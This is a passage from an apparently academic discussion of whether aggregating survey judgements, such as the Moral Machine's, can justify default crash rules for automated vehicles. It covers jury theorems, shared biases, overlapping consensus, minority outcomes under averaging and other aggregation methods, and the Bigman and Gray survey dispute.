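Conitzer and colleagues hoped that individual moral mistakes would cancel out when many people's judgements were combined. The mathematics behind this hope goes back to the first jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

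With 101 voters, the majority is right if at least 51 of them are. If each voter is right with probability 0.6, the chance of this is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98.$$

The theorem works for the same reason that a slightly biased coin, tossed many times, will almost certainly land more often on its favoured side. The table shows how quickly this happens and the effect of the opposite bias.

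| Number of voters | Each right with probability 0.6 | Each right with probability 0.51 | Each right with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |
| 10,001 | Almost 100% | 98% | Almost 0% |

If each voter is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is very likely to be right. But adding voters makes the majority less reliable when each voter is more likely to be wrong. Researchers can't tell from an opinion survey which is the case, because it records people's answers but not whether those answers are right.

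If the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem held for the Moral Machine, so that its millions of players judged independently and each did better than a coin toss on every question, any majority would almost certainly be right. That would include the majority for sparing people of higher status and even the tiny majority for staying on course. A defender might say that people are reliable about age but not about status. That may be true, but then the case for sparing the young depends on a reason to trust people about age, which the theorem doesn't provide.

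The theorem can also support incompatible conclusions. In the society divided over age, plurality selects +3, and a version of the theorem for three or more options implies that the plurality winner is probably correct. Yet 60% say no when asked whether to favour the young, and Condorcet's original theorem would make that answer probably correct. The assumptions can't hold for both questions at once. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss a related problem, raised by the philosopher David Estlund, that voters' reliability can change when several options are grouped into one. They think this is serious only when one option is much more specific than the other. Still, anyone who relies on the theorem has to explain why people are reliable about the question in the form the survey used.

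### A bias that everyone shares

The assumption of independence is even harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because of shared influences, such as misleading evidence they have all seen or concepts they learned from the same language. Moral Machine players mostly answered alone, but they all looked at the same kind of picture.

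Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that some common bias affects a whole electorate. Without it, each voter is right with probability 0.6, and with it, each is right with probability 0.4. The chance that a majority of 101 voters is right is then

$$0.8 \times 0.98 + 0.2 \times 0.02 \approx 0.79.$$

With a million voters, the majority is almost certainly right if there is no bias and almost certainly wrong if there is. Its overall chance of being right is therefore 80%, which is the chance that there is no bias, and adding more voters cannot raise it further.

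This ceiling is easy to miss because, over many questions of this kind, each voter would still be right 56% of the time. Someone who knew only that figure and assumed that voters err independently would expect the majority of a million voters to be almost always right. The one-in-five chance is invented, and nobody knows how likely a common bias is in judgements about crashes. But the ceiling depends only on that chance, so collecting more judgements can't remove it.

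Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a general tension behind this example. Voters' errors are independent only once we hold fixed everything that influences all of them. But we then have to ask whether people are reliable in these particular circumstances, and sometimes they aren't. If an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer recorded by a security camera, most jurors will be wrong about this defendant, even if they are right about most defendants, and adding jurors makes a wrongful conviction more likely.

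Their own version of the theorem assumes only that voters are more often reliable than unreliable across different circumstances. Accuracy then still rises with group size, but only up to a ceiling. This supports surveying 1,000 people over asking a single official who is no more reliable than they are, but it gives little reason to prefer 40 million judgements to a few thousand.

Reducing the chance of a shared bias can improve a majority's accuracy more than adding voters. If 101 people had time and information that cut the chance of bias from one in five to one in ten, their majority would be right about 88% of the time, which is more often than any number of voters could manage with the original bias. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that discussion ideally makes each voter more reliable by spreading evidence around the group, and that this matters more than the loss of independence between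 people's errors that some writers have worried about. This favours a citizens' jury over a larger online game, provided the discussion doesn't introduce a bias of its own.

A small group of experts could in theory do better still. Five people who are each right with probability 0.8 produce a correct majority 94% of the time. If 96 people who are each right with probability 0.51 join them, the majority is correct only about 69% of the time. But someone would first have to identify the five experts. Estlund argues that we can't establish beyond reasonable doubt who is more competent, and that those excluded could rightly object to being ruled by the others. His argument has some force in ethics, where even philosophers' expertise is in doubt.

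### Prejudices that nearly everyone once held

A moral view can be widely shared and still be biased. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane mention past views about the subordinate role of women, the superiority of white people and the treatment of heretics. Many people, and in some cases almost everyone, held these views. A survey at the time would have found large and stable majorities for them, and a bigger survey would only have measured the same prejudice more precisely.

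Dietrich and Spiekermann suggest that people can't remain systematically wrong once they know it, because they could reverse their judgements. This works when people can check their judgements against what happens, as a forecaster who is usually wrong about rain can the next day. But a society has no comparable way to find out that it is wrong about whom it may enslave or burn, so the error can last for centuries.

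Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane add that future people may regard some of today's intuitions as prejudices, including the priority of humans over animals. That priority is the strongest preference in the Moral Machine and looks safest for a default. The example shows that even the least controversial part of a default isn't certain to be right, though it doesn't show that the preference is wrong.

The historical argument shows that majorities can be wrong but, as Paulo and colleagues reply to Harris, it doesn't show that they usually are, and individual philosophers can be wrong too. The famous errors are also a biased sample, because people rarely cite the cases where majorities were right, such as the long-standing agreement that it is wrong to kill a neighbour for his possessions. And when we call the old views prejudices, we rely on judgements that are now widely shared, so we can't consistently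 treat wide agreement as worthless.

It also matters who agreed. Many of the people who suffered under the old views presumably did not share them, and their opinions counted for little. Agreement is better evidence when it includes the people who would lose from the rule, because self-interest can't explain their support. The Moral Machine partly meets this condition, since older players also preferred to spare the young. Bias is still possible, because people can absorb a low opinion of their own group.

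### Whether there is anything to be right about

Jury theorems assume that one answer is correct regardless of how people vote. Some critics deny this for political and moral questions, which they think are about values or preferences rather than facts. If they are right, there is no correct weight to give youth, so a vote on age can't be evidence of one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorems don't require moral facts that hold for everyone everywhere. A moral standard that a society had constructed for itself would be enough, as long as it existed before the vote. People could then be right or wrong about what their own standard implies for crashes, much as judges can be about a constitution.

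Paulo and colleagues mention a more radical possibility, moral relativism, on which the truth of a moral judgement depends on the beliefs, traditions or practices of an individual or group. If what a society believes is right for that society, its agreement on a rule helps to make the rule right. This would answer the complaint that the default is merely popular, but it would also imply that a society that agreed on slavery was right to practise it, at least by the only standard available. Relativists would still need a way to work out what a divided society believes. In the example about age, they would have to choose between +0.95, +3 and zero.

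### Agreement between people who make different mistakes

A better defence of agreement as evidence appeals to the variety of people who agree. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane say that an intuition is often thought to gain support when people from different cultures share it, as long as nobody has shown it to be biased. A prejudice that one society teaches its children is less likely to affect another with a different history.

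If two very large societies each have the one-in-five chance of bias used earlier, and their biases are independent, each majority is right 80% of the time. Another million voters from either society would not change that. Both majorities are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time (64 out of 68). If three such societies agree, the figure is over 98%.

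The gain depends on the biases being separate. If all three societies have the same bias, the figure falls back to 80%. Some biases may be common to all humans, and cross-cultural evidence can't detect those. For example, every player of the Moral Machine was human, so their agreement can't show that the preference for humans over pets is more than loyalty to one's own species. The cross-cultural evidence also supports the direction of the preferences better than their strength, which varies between regions.

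Agreement among ethical theories has a similar problem, because a theory that philosophers adjusted to match a common intuition can't provide independent evidence for that intuition. Agreement between theories with different starting points is stronger evidence, as in their rejection of ethnicity as a reason for choosing victims.

Agreement among different moral theories can give us more confidence in a few broad judgements, but it does little to settle how much weight to give to youth, because the theories disagree about that.

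### Justifying a rule without proving it true

Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus avoids the question of truth. He thought that people in a free society will always hold different religions, philosophies and moral outlooks, many of them reasonable. In his view, the state should base its fundamental rules on what people can accept from within these different outlooks, rather than on any one of them. A Christian may oppose choosing crash victims by ethnicity because God made everyone, a Kantian because everyone has dignity, and a utilitarian because the practice would cause fear and resentment. A ban can then be justified to all three without any of them having to prove the others wrong.

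Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, apply this idea to automated vehicles. They want a middle way between Himmelreich's political argument and Keeling's reply that a rule must also be moral. Keeling's reply raises the problem of whose moral outlook decides, so they ask whether a rule is acceptable on grounds that all reasonable citizens share.

Their method is a version of reflective equilibrium that starts only from commitments people share, which surveys can help identify. For instance, people may believe both that everyone has a right to mobility and that nobody may impose serious health risks on others, and a rule for vehicles has to reconcile the two. A crash rule is justified if it belongs to the most plausible system of shared commitments that results from this process.

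Testing a rule against a society's shared commitments is different from adopting whatever a survey finds. Even if three quarters of a society wanted to spare the young, that preference would fail if it conflicted with a more important shared commitment, such as equality before the law. A rule that few people have thought of can also succeed if it follows from things everyone accepts.

Brändle and Schmidt prefer this approach for two main reasons. The first is stability. A mere compromise between groups lasts only as long as the balance of power between them. If the divided society settled on +0.95 as a compromise, those who favour the old would try to reopen the question as soon as their numbers grew. People have more reason to uphold a rule that fits their own convictions about justice, and engineers and manufacturers also need rules that last. The second reason is political autonomy. People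 who can see a rule as one they would have made themselves are in an important sense governing themselves.

The second reason is controversial. Some have recently tried to justify Rawls's approach by appeal to political autonomy or political community. Andersson argues in *Autonomy, Community, and the Justification of Public Reason* that in realistic circumstances these values will often become reasons to oppose the approach. Brändle and Schmidt concede that their two arguments may not convince someone who already favours a different view of legitimacy.

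Much also depends on what "reasonable" means. Rawls, roughly, counts people as reasonable if they are willing to live with others on fair terms. This excludes someone who wants vehicles to spare his own ethnic group first, so the approach can reject a popular prejudice, but it does so using a moral standard of fairness that didn't come from the survey. That seems to me a strength, though it means the consensus isn't a neutral report of what everybody thinks.

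Even a successful overlapping consensus doesn't show that a rule is true. Only citizens take part, so they could agree on a rule that unjustly ignores the interests of animals. The consensus may also have little content. Brändle and Schmidt think the available solutions may depend on how substantial a society's overlapping consensus is. Where people share little, the rule is again open to the complaint that it is thin.

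### Whether a public default should be thin

One answer to that complaint is that a public default ought to be thin. It is a rule the state imposes on everyone, affecting their rights to life and bodily integrity, and not a complete account of whom it would be best to save. Brändle and Schmidt point out that such regulation also restricts what people may choose, build and sell. In their view, rules about fundamental rights need a justification that people with different outlooks can share.

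A woman of 75 in the divided society might ask why vehicles give less weight to her life than to a younger person's. The legislator could answer that the mean was +0.95, or that the largest group wanted +3. She doesn't have to accept either reason, especially as most people didn't want vehicles to favour the young at all. A default that leaves age out avoids putting her in this position. Even people who think age matters morally can accept that default if they believe the state shouldn't enforce a disputed view about it.

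The preferences that a shared rule leaves out are often ones the state had no right to impose, so part of what the objection counts as a loss is a good reason to leave them out. But this defence works better for most laws than for a crash policy. People can each follow their own religion if the law leaves it out. A vehicle will still do something in a crash that the default policy doesn't cover, and the manufacturer's choices will then determine who dies.

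A thin default therefore needs a fallback, such as braking in lane or choosing at random, for the cases it leaves open. People who disagree about age might still accept a common procedure, as people who want different candidates accept an election. However, the 40% who chose +3 would sometimes see a vehicle kill a child they think it should have saved. They could ask for a reason, as the woman of 75 did. The legislator could answer "we could not agree", but would also have to explain why this fallback is fairer than the others.

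## What aggregation does to people who disagree

The same default rule applies to every crash dilemma, so people who disagree with it may lose again and again. They have less hope of winning later than people who lose an election. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton worked out how often a minority loses when a system averages voters' preference vectors, as Noothigattu and colleagues' system does.

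### Two groups and the angle between them

Feffer and colleagues model a population with only two groups, in which the minority makes up a share α of less than half. Everyone within a group has the same preference vector. Any sensible method will satisfy both groups when they agree, so the analysis covers only disputed cases and measures what share of them the minority wins.

Suppose that 70% of people care only about how many lives the vehicle saves, and 30% care only about sparing those who cross legally. If each group's priorities are written as a vector of weights on lives and legality, the two vectors are 90 degrees apart. The average across all the people gives lives a weight of 0.7 and legality a weight of 0.3. When one option does better on lives and the other on legality, the vehicle chooses the minority's preferred option only if the difference in legality is more than 7/3 times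 as large as the difference in lives.

How often the two groups disagree depends on the angle between their vectors. Subtracting the second option's features from the first's gives an arrow on the graph. A group prefers the first option if the arrow points less than 90 degrees away from the group's vector, and the second option otherwise. A line at right angles to the group's vector therefore divides the arrows into those two cases. If the two groups' vectors are φ degrees apart, their dividing lines also cross at φ degrees, and the groups disagree only about arrows in two opposite wedges between the lines, each φ degrees wide. If arrows are equally likely to point in any direction, the groups disagree in 2φ/360, or φ/180, of cases, which is half of them in this example.

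The same reasoning applies to the average vector and the majority's vector. If they are θ degrees apart, they disagree in θ/180 of all cases. These are exactly the disputes that the minority wins, because the average lies between the two groups' vectors and so never goes against both groups at once. The minority's share of the disputes is therefore

$$\frac{\theta/180}{\varphi/180} = \frac{\theta}{\varphi}, \qquad \text{where} \quad \tan\theta = \frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cos\varphi}.$$

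In the example, tan θ is 0.3/0.7, so θ is about 23 degrees and the minority wins 23/90 of the disputes, or 26%. The table gives the results for other angles and for a smaller minority.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes won by a minority of 30% | Disputes won by a minority of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28.3% | 8.7% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% | 7.0% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% | 4.8% |
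| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| 170° | 94% | 4.3% | 0.7% |

The further apart the groups are, the smaller the share of disputes the minority wins, because averaging cancels the opposing parts of their vectors and leaves a remainder in the majority's direction. In the extreme case, the 70% majority wants to spare the young and the 30% minority wants to spare the old just as strongly. The average weight is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in favour of the young. This is smaller than the majority's own weight, but only a vector's direction affects which option scores higher, so the vehicle does what the majority wants every time.

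Groups that are further apart have more disputes, but the minority wins a small enough share of them that its total wins fall. As the angle between the groups grows from 120 to 150 degrees, the disputes that a 30% minority wins fall from 14% of all cases to 10%.

Even so, this minority does better under averaging than it would under an ordinary vote. If the two groups voted dilemma by dilemma, the majority would win every dispute, whatever the angle between the groups' views. As long as people report their views honestly, "tyranny of the majority" describes averaging well only when the groups are nearly opposed.

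### When people misreport their views

Feffer and colleagues then let each group report whatever vector serves it best, provided it has the same length as everyone else's. The majority can always choose a vector that makes the average point exactly in the direction it wants, whatever the minority reports.

This is because the minority's report can pull the average sideways from the majority's true vector by at most α, which happens when the report is at right angles to that vector. The majority can pull the other way by up to 1 − α, which is larger. In the example, the majority would report a weight of 0.90 for lives and −0.43 for legality, as if it wanted vehicles to target people who cross legally. The legality weights then cancel (0.7 × −0.43 + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0), and the vehicle counts only lives.

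The minority can exaggerate too, but it gains much less. If the groups are 150 degrees apart and only the minority misreports, its share of the disputes rises from 12.5% to about 17%.

If both groups misreport, the outcome depends on whether a pure-strategy equilibrium exists, meaning a pair of definite reports from which neither group could gain by changing its own report alone. In any such equilibrium, the average must match the majority's true vector, because otherwise the majority could gain by changing its report to make it match. The majority therefore wins every dispute. The minority's best report is the one that pulls the average most strongly sideways, but its only effect is to make the majority shift its own report the other way.

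Feffer and colleagues proved that this equilibrium exists exactly when the angle between the groups' true vectors is less than

$$180^\circ - \arcsin\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

For a minority of 30%, the limit is about 155 degrees. Suppose the groups are 170 degrees apart. To cancel the minority's pull, the majority has to lean about 25 degrees away from the minority, which takes it past the point directly opposite the minority's true vector. The shorter way round the circle between the two groups is now on the other side. If the minority exaggerates in that direction instead, the average agrees with it in about 23% of all cases, up from 6%. The majority would then lean the other way, the minority would switch back, and neither would have a reason to stop. For a minority of 45%, this instability begins at about 125 degrees, so it is mainly a problem for groups that are similar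 in size and strongly opposed.

We don't know whether real voters would do any of this. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group don't need to coordinate, as long as each of them knows the group sizes and the direction of the average. Moral Machine players knew neither, and they had no reason to lie because nothing depended on their answers. People would have a reason if a government announced that their answers would set its default. Voters wouldn't report weights directly, but a campaign group could easily turn the strategy into advice such as "when the numbers are equal, spare the people crossing illegally."

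The model gives all reports the same length, but in the system of Noothigattu and colleagues, voters who answer more consistently get longer vectors. If the minority's vectors were twice as long as the majority's, its 30% would count as 46%. If they were half as long, it would count as 18%. The actual system could therefore give a minority more or less weight than the model suggests. It also gives voters a second way to gain influence, by feigning consistency.

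### How far apart people are

The model's most worrying results concern groups that are more than 90 degrees apart. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) fitted one preference vector to the Moral Machine answers from each of 137 countries and found that two countries were about 21 degrees apart on average and 54 degrees at most. In the two-group model, a minority of 30% would win 29.8% of disputes at 21 degrees and 28.7% at 54 degrees, so averaging would leave it close to its proportional share. The average vector also agreed with every country's own vector on at least about 81% of comparisons.

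These figures are reassuring about differences between countries but are weak evidence about differences between people, because pooling a country's answers hides the disagreements within it. A minority with members in every country would not show up at all. The same analysis included two sets of individual voters. The vectors of 404 participants in a study of kidney allocation were 57 degrees apart on average and up to 147, and those of 19 voters at the food charity in Pittsburgh were 62 degrees apart on average and up to 110. Some of this distance is probably error, since vectors estimated from a limited number of answers will look further apart than people's views really are. Views about kidneys and food may also be more varied than views about crashes. But individual disagreement about crashes could well be two or three times as large as the country data suggest.

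Another weakness of the model is its assumption that arrows point equally in all directions. In the full set of Moral Machine features, people agree about many comparisons, such as five humans against one cat. That agreement shouldn't reassure anyone if a default is needed mainly for the cases people argue about. Baharav and colleagues tested this by keeping only the two features on which the countries' vectors differed most, large women and male executives. The average angle rose to 80 degrees, and some countries were directly opposed. The country that did worst agreed with the average vector on only about 0.3% of comparisons. Few people would want a vehicle to consider either feature, but the test shows that averaging can look fair across all cases and still overrule some voters almost completely on a particular question.

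Real groups are not uniform, and Feffer and colleagues treat them as uniform only to isolate the effect of averaging. When many groups overlap, someone in the minority on age may be in the majority on legality, which spreads the losses around, but someone who dissents on most questions still loses on most of them.

### Other ways to combine the same views

If averaging gives a distant minority too little, one could combine the vectors differently. The table applies several methods to a 30% minority whose vector is 150 degrees from the majority's, assuming everyone answers honestly.

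| Method | Disputes the minority wins | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average vector | 12.5% | Distant minorities get little |
| Median of each weight | 0% | The majority always wins |
| One randomly chosen person's view | 30% on average | Chance decides, and the person may hold an extreme view |
| Several group models, with a majority vote | 0% | Someone still has to choose how the models vote |
| Angular mean | 30% | It may give a feature more weight than anyone wanted |
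| Proportional voting across many crashes | About 30% | Identical crashes can end differently |

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each weight separately. One person can't gain by exaggerating, because moving an extreme value further out doesn't change which value is in the middle. A coordinated group can sometimes gain by doing so. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which applies medians to the human feedback that trains language models, warns that a median rule can become open to manipulation when there are many features and the weights are uncertain. Both conditions hold for the Moral Machine data.

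If voters fall into two groups and everyone within a group gives the same weights, the median of every weight is the majority's, so the minority never wins. Feffer and colleagues think the median might therefore be worse than averaging. The median can also discard a preference that every voter shares. Suppose one voter cares only about lives, another only about children and a third only about legality. Two of the three give each feature a weight of zero, so all three medians are zero. The vehicle would then be indifferent between two options even if one were better on all three features.

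Another method is to pick one person at random and follow her vector. Economists call this random dictatorship. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's report matters only if she is picked, and then she wants it to be accurate. A minority of 30% has a 30% chance of getting its way.

A government could make the draw once and use the result for every vehicle, or make a new draw for each crash. A single draw produces a stable default, but giving the minority a 30% chance of deciding every case is not much of a compromise. New draws give the minority its share over time, but make each crash a lottery. Feffer and colleagues cite economists who think such methods leave too much to chance and may be unsuitable for momentous decisions. Unlike the coin toss that Taurek defended, a lottery over opinions doesn't give each potential victim an equal chance of being saved, because it might select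 the opinion of someone who would always sacrifice the homeless person.

Noothigattu and colleagues suggested replacing the single average with a few models, each representing a cluster of similar voters. This would describe a divided public more accurately. They left open how to find the clusters and how to combine the models in an emergency, since their theorem about voting rules would no longer apply.

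A mixture of models records the disagreement between groups but doesn't resolve it, so a minority's influence depends on how the models are combined. If each model votes with the weight of its cluster and the majority wins, a minority facing one large majority has no influence, which is less than averaging would give it. It does better only if there are several clusters and it can join different majorities on different questions. If the vehicle instead picks a model at random, the method becomes a random dictatorship of groups.

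**The angular mean.** Baharav and colleagues propose a method that keeps a single fixed vector. The ordinary mean is the vector whose squared distances from the voters' vectors have the smallest total. The angular mean uses squared angles instead. With two groups, it minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta^2 + \alpha\,(\varphi-\theta)^2,$$

and the minimum is at θ = αφ. The minority's share of the disputes, θ/φ, is then exactly α. When the groups are 150 degrees apart, the angular mean is 45 degrees from the majority's vector, compared with 19 degrees for the ordinary mean.

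Baharav and colleagues proved that, for any number of groups, each group agrees with the angular mean on at least its proportional share of comparisons if arrows are equally likely to point in any direction. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it includes the cases on which everyone agrees. Two groups 60 degrees apart agree in two thirds of all cases, so a minority of 30% could lose every dispute and still have more than its guaranteed share. Baharav and colleagues recognise this problem and also define a measure limited to contested comparisons.

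The angular mean can also achieve proportionality in an odd way. Suppose the majority cares only about sparing the young, with a vector of (1, 0), while the minority prefers to spare the old and cares somewhat about legality, with a vector of (−0.87, 0.5). The angular mean is (0.71, 0.71). Legality counts as much as youth, although the majority gave it no weight and even the minority gave it only 0.5. The minority wins more disputes because the policy gives more weight to legality, a side issue, but the policy still favours the young on the central question of age.

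The method also does not prevent misreporting. In the example of lives and legality, the majority could still restore its own vector by shifting its reported vector about 39 degrees away from the minority's, instead of 25.

Chandak and colleagues replace the fixed vector with proportional voting, which aims for fairness over a series of decisions. They point out that ordinary voting lets a 51% group that always votes the same way make every decision. One of their remedies, the Method of Equal Shares, gives every voter the same budget. Each decision uses up a set amount, taken only from the voters who support it. Over ten disputes, a minority of 30% has enough budget for three decisions and the majority has enough for seven. When they let models of different countries vote on Moral Machine dilemmas, their proportional rules spread satisfaction more equally than a single global model did.

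The Method of Equal Shares requires the number of decisions in advance, which nobody knows for crashes. Another rule, Sequential Phragmén, works without this information. But any rule of this kind depends on who won earlier disputes, so vehicles would need a shared record of them, and two identical crashes could have different outcomes because of it. A government would have to tell a bereaved family that the vehicle spared the other group because it was the minority's turn to decide. People might accept that explanation for food donations, but it is hard to imagine anyone accepting it for a death.

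All these methods take people's views as given, but discussion before the vote might change them. In the model, if discussion brought two groups from 150 degrees apart to 90, a minority of 30% would win 26% of the disputes instead of 12.5%, and there would be fewer disputes. The minority would then lose 37% of all cases instead of 73%, even with ordinary averaging.

Feffer and colleagues recommend discussion alongside voting and doubt that better mechanisms alone can reconcile conflicting values. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of kidney allocation, supports their view. It found that models often misrepresent how individuals decide, and aggregating inaccurate models can't produce a result that represents the population. Discussion brought out parts of people's reasoning that surveys often miss, and the study suggests combining discussion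 with citizens' assemblies.

In a discussion, members of a minority may give way because they are outnumbered rather than persuaded, and the angle would shrink in either case. Some groups may also finish as far apart as they began, so an assembly would still need one of the other methods to reach a decision.

### Whether a minority should win its share

Feffer and colleagues treat a share of disputes below α as a shortfall. That standard is natural for some decisions. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, a university department hires someone every year, and a fifth of its members work on one topic. Those members should get a colleague in their field at least once every five years, and they benefit from those hires.

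Crash dilemmas are different because the voters who win a dispute are usually not in the crash. They get the satisfaction of having their principles followed, while strangers live or die as a result. If one view is mistaken, giving it 30% of the disputes means vehicles kill the wrong people in 30% of them. Proportionality makes more sense when both views are reasonable and nobody can show which is right. It could then give the minority a reason to accept a default that would otherwise always go against it.

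Proportionality also protects opinions regardless of their content. If 5% of voters wanted vehicles to spare their own ethnic group first, a strictly proportional method would let them win 5% of the disputes over that preference. Someone would have to exclude such views before combining the rest, as CREP does.

Most importantly, the people who disagree with a default may not be the people it endangers. Suppose 1% of voters are homeless, and everyone else wants vehicles to spare executives before homeless people. A proportional method would spare the homeless person in one of every hundred crashes that force this choice. If it covered social status, the German commission's prohibition on distinctions by personal features would stop vehicles from counting homelessness against anyone in any of these crashes, however few homeless people had voted.

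## Whether surveys capture what people think is right

If people's survey answers don't express what they think is right, no method of combining those answers can fix the problem. There is reason to doubt the answers collected by the Moral Machine, because the game only let players choose who would die. For example, a player who thought that a vehicle should ignore whether someone is homeless could not say so.

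### Adding an option to treat people equally

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this matters. They recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain through an online panel, aiming to match each country's population in age, sex and ethnicity, though older people remained slightly under-represented. After excluding 647 people who failed an attention check, they had 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons.

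Participants answered eight general questions about how vehicles should behave, one for each feature in the Moral Machine except species. A randomly chosen group of 1,129 had to pick a side, for example whether vehicles should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

The forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine results. When participants could choose equal treatment, it was the most common answer to every question except the one about numbers. But the wording favored this option, because it was the only one that didn't mention killing, and some people may have assumed that nobody would die. Bigman and Gray therefore asked another 843 Americans the questions with the option reworded, so that the vehicle would "decide who to kill and who to save without considering" the feature in question.

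| Feature | Forced choice | With an option to treat both groups equally | With an option to ignore the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 87.7% save women | 97.9% equal | 92.6% ignore |
| Fitness | Most save the fit | Equality most common | 88.8% ignore |
| Social status | 79.7% save people of higher status | Equality most common | 84.7% ignore |
| Age | 96.1% save children | 77.3% equal, 22.2% save children | 61.1% ignore, 38.8% save children |
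| Crossing legally | Most save the lawful | Equality most common | 53.1% save the lawful |
| Number of lives | 99.6% save more | 39.7% equal, 60.0% save more | 17.9% ignore, 81.6% save more |

Hölzer reports that the share of people who would save those of higher status fell from 79.7% to 12.7% once they had an alternative, which is among the most striking changes.

The forced answers still reflected a preference for saving children. If the 77.3% who wanted equal treatment for young and old had split evenly when they had to choose, about 61% of participants would have saved children, not 96.1%. (In the society divided over age, the indifferent 35% do split evenly without an equality option, and the young are favoured by 57.5% to 42.5%.) Most people who want vehicles to ignore age would apparently save the child if they had to pick someone, so a forced choice measures their second preference.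 A legislator could use that if vehicles had to take age into account, but a car can brake or stay in its lane without doing so.

Bigman and Gray also asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people in danger, while the other's also depended on personal features such as age, sex and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of participants. This is weaker evidence about age than it looks, because a participant who wanted to favour children had to choose a car that also favoured the rich.

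### The disputed figure on saving more lives

Paulo and Kirchmair suggest that the most important finding of their 2025 book may be that most people think it right to protect the larger group. As evidence, they cite Bigman and Gray's article, reporting that 81.6% of respondents still preferred to save more lives when they could choose to treat everyone equally. Hölzer objects that the article's supplement gives 81.6% for equal treatment and 17.9% for saving more lives. If Hölzer is right, the book would lose a central piece of evidence.

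Hölzer read the table as printed, but its figures for this question are reversed, so Paulo and Kirchmair's figure is correct. Paulo and colleagues had already noted the error in their 2024 chapter and reported that Bigman had confirmed it to them. The text of the original article also fits the corrected version. Bigman and Gray describe the answers about lawfulness as the only substantial departure from their earlier results, which they could hardly have written if support for equality on the question of numbers had jumped from 39.7% to 81.6%.

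Saving more lives is also the only one of the eight preferences that had majority support in all three versions of the question. That makes it the most secure of the eight, though its support ranged from 60.0% to 99.6%. (Bigman and Gray didn't ask about humans and pets.)

Part of this variation may come from the phrase "treat equally", which is ambiguous when the groups differ in size, as when a vehicle must kill either one person or five.

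| Possible meaning of "treat equally" | What the vehicle does | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Every person counts the same | Saves the five | 1 |
| Both groups have the same chance | Chooses at random | 3 on average |
| The size of the group makes no difference, and the vehicle stays on course | Kills whoever is ahead | 1 or 5 |

Someone who had the first meaning in mind agrees with the people who chose to save more lives. The reworded option seems to exclude that meaning, since a vehicle can't give every person equal weight without considering how many people there are. Support for equality was less than half as high with that wording. Some of the original 39.7% probably didn't want vehicles to ignore the number of people, although the two samples also differed in other ways.

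Paulo and colleagues expect that random choice would lose support if a survey spelled out that the larger group would die about half the time. They point out that only 0.3% of participants wanted to save the smaller group. That figure doesn't fully support their prediction, because someone who shares Taurek's view could accept the death of the larger group as the result of a fair lottery without wishing for it.

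The preference for saving more lives also depends on how the vehicle would save them. Hölzer cites a study in which about 90% of people thought it permissible to divert a runaway trolley away from a larger group, but only about 10% approved of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Paulo and Kirchmair describe a similar case in which an empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to steer a small car with one passenger into its path. They judge this impermissible, although one person would die instead of five. A default that only minimised deaths would require it. The 81.6% answered a question that did not mention such a case.

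### The Moral Machine team's reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues responded to the experiments in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They accepted that the method of measurement can affect the results, but defended their own method and criticised the alternative.

Their main criticism concerned wording. An option to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds attractive, but one could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. The reworded option, which they regard as a compromise between these descriptions, reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Asking directly about equality may also encourage people to give the answer that makes them look good.

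They also argued that players who wanted vehicles to ignore age could have ignored it themselves. Every scenario varied at least two features, so these players could have decided by legality or by whether the car swerved. If millions had done this, the average effect of age would have been close to zero. The Moral Machine could therefore, in principle, detect a widespread wish to ignore age. But players had to work out this strategy themselves and apply it consistently, which is much harder than ticking a box.

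Their best evidence comes from a part of the game they had not published before. After 13 decisions, players could visit a page with nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a player could put it in the middle to value both equally. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the player's preference, based on her earlier choices. More than 99% of the players who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the team data from 585,531 people.

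The results mostly agreed with the original findings, except on social status. The preferences for saving humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally remained strong, and treating both sides equally was not the most common position for any of them. Equal treatment was the most common position for sex, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving against staying on course, which had all produced only weak preferences in the game. Players had favoured people of higher status in their choices, but on the slider they mostly treated people of higher and lower status equally.

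Awad and colleagues think the preference for high-status people in the game may reflect an implicit bias that players would not want a vehicle to act on. According to Paulo and colleagues, Bonnefon has explained that the team included status and fitness partly to make clear that nobody should blindly follow the results. So neither side in this dispute treats this preference as a considered judgement, and a default that reproduced it would misrepresent the public.

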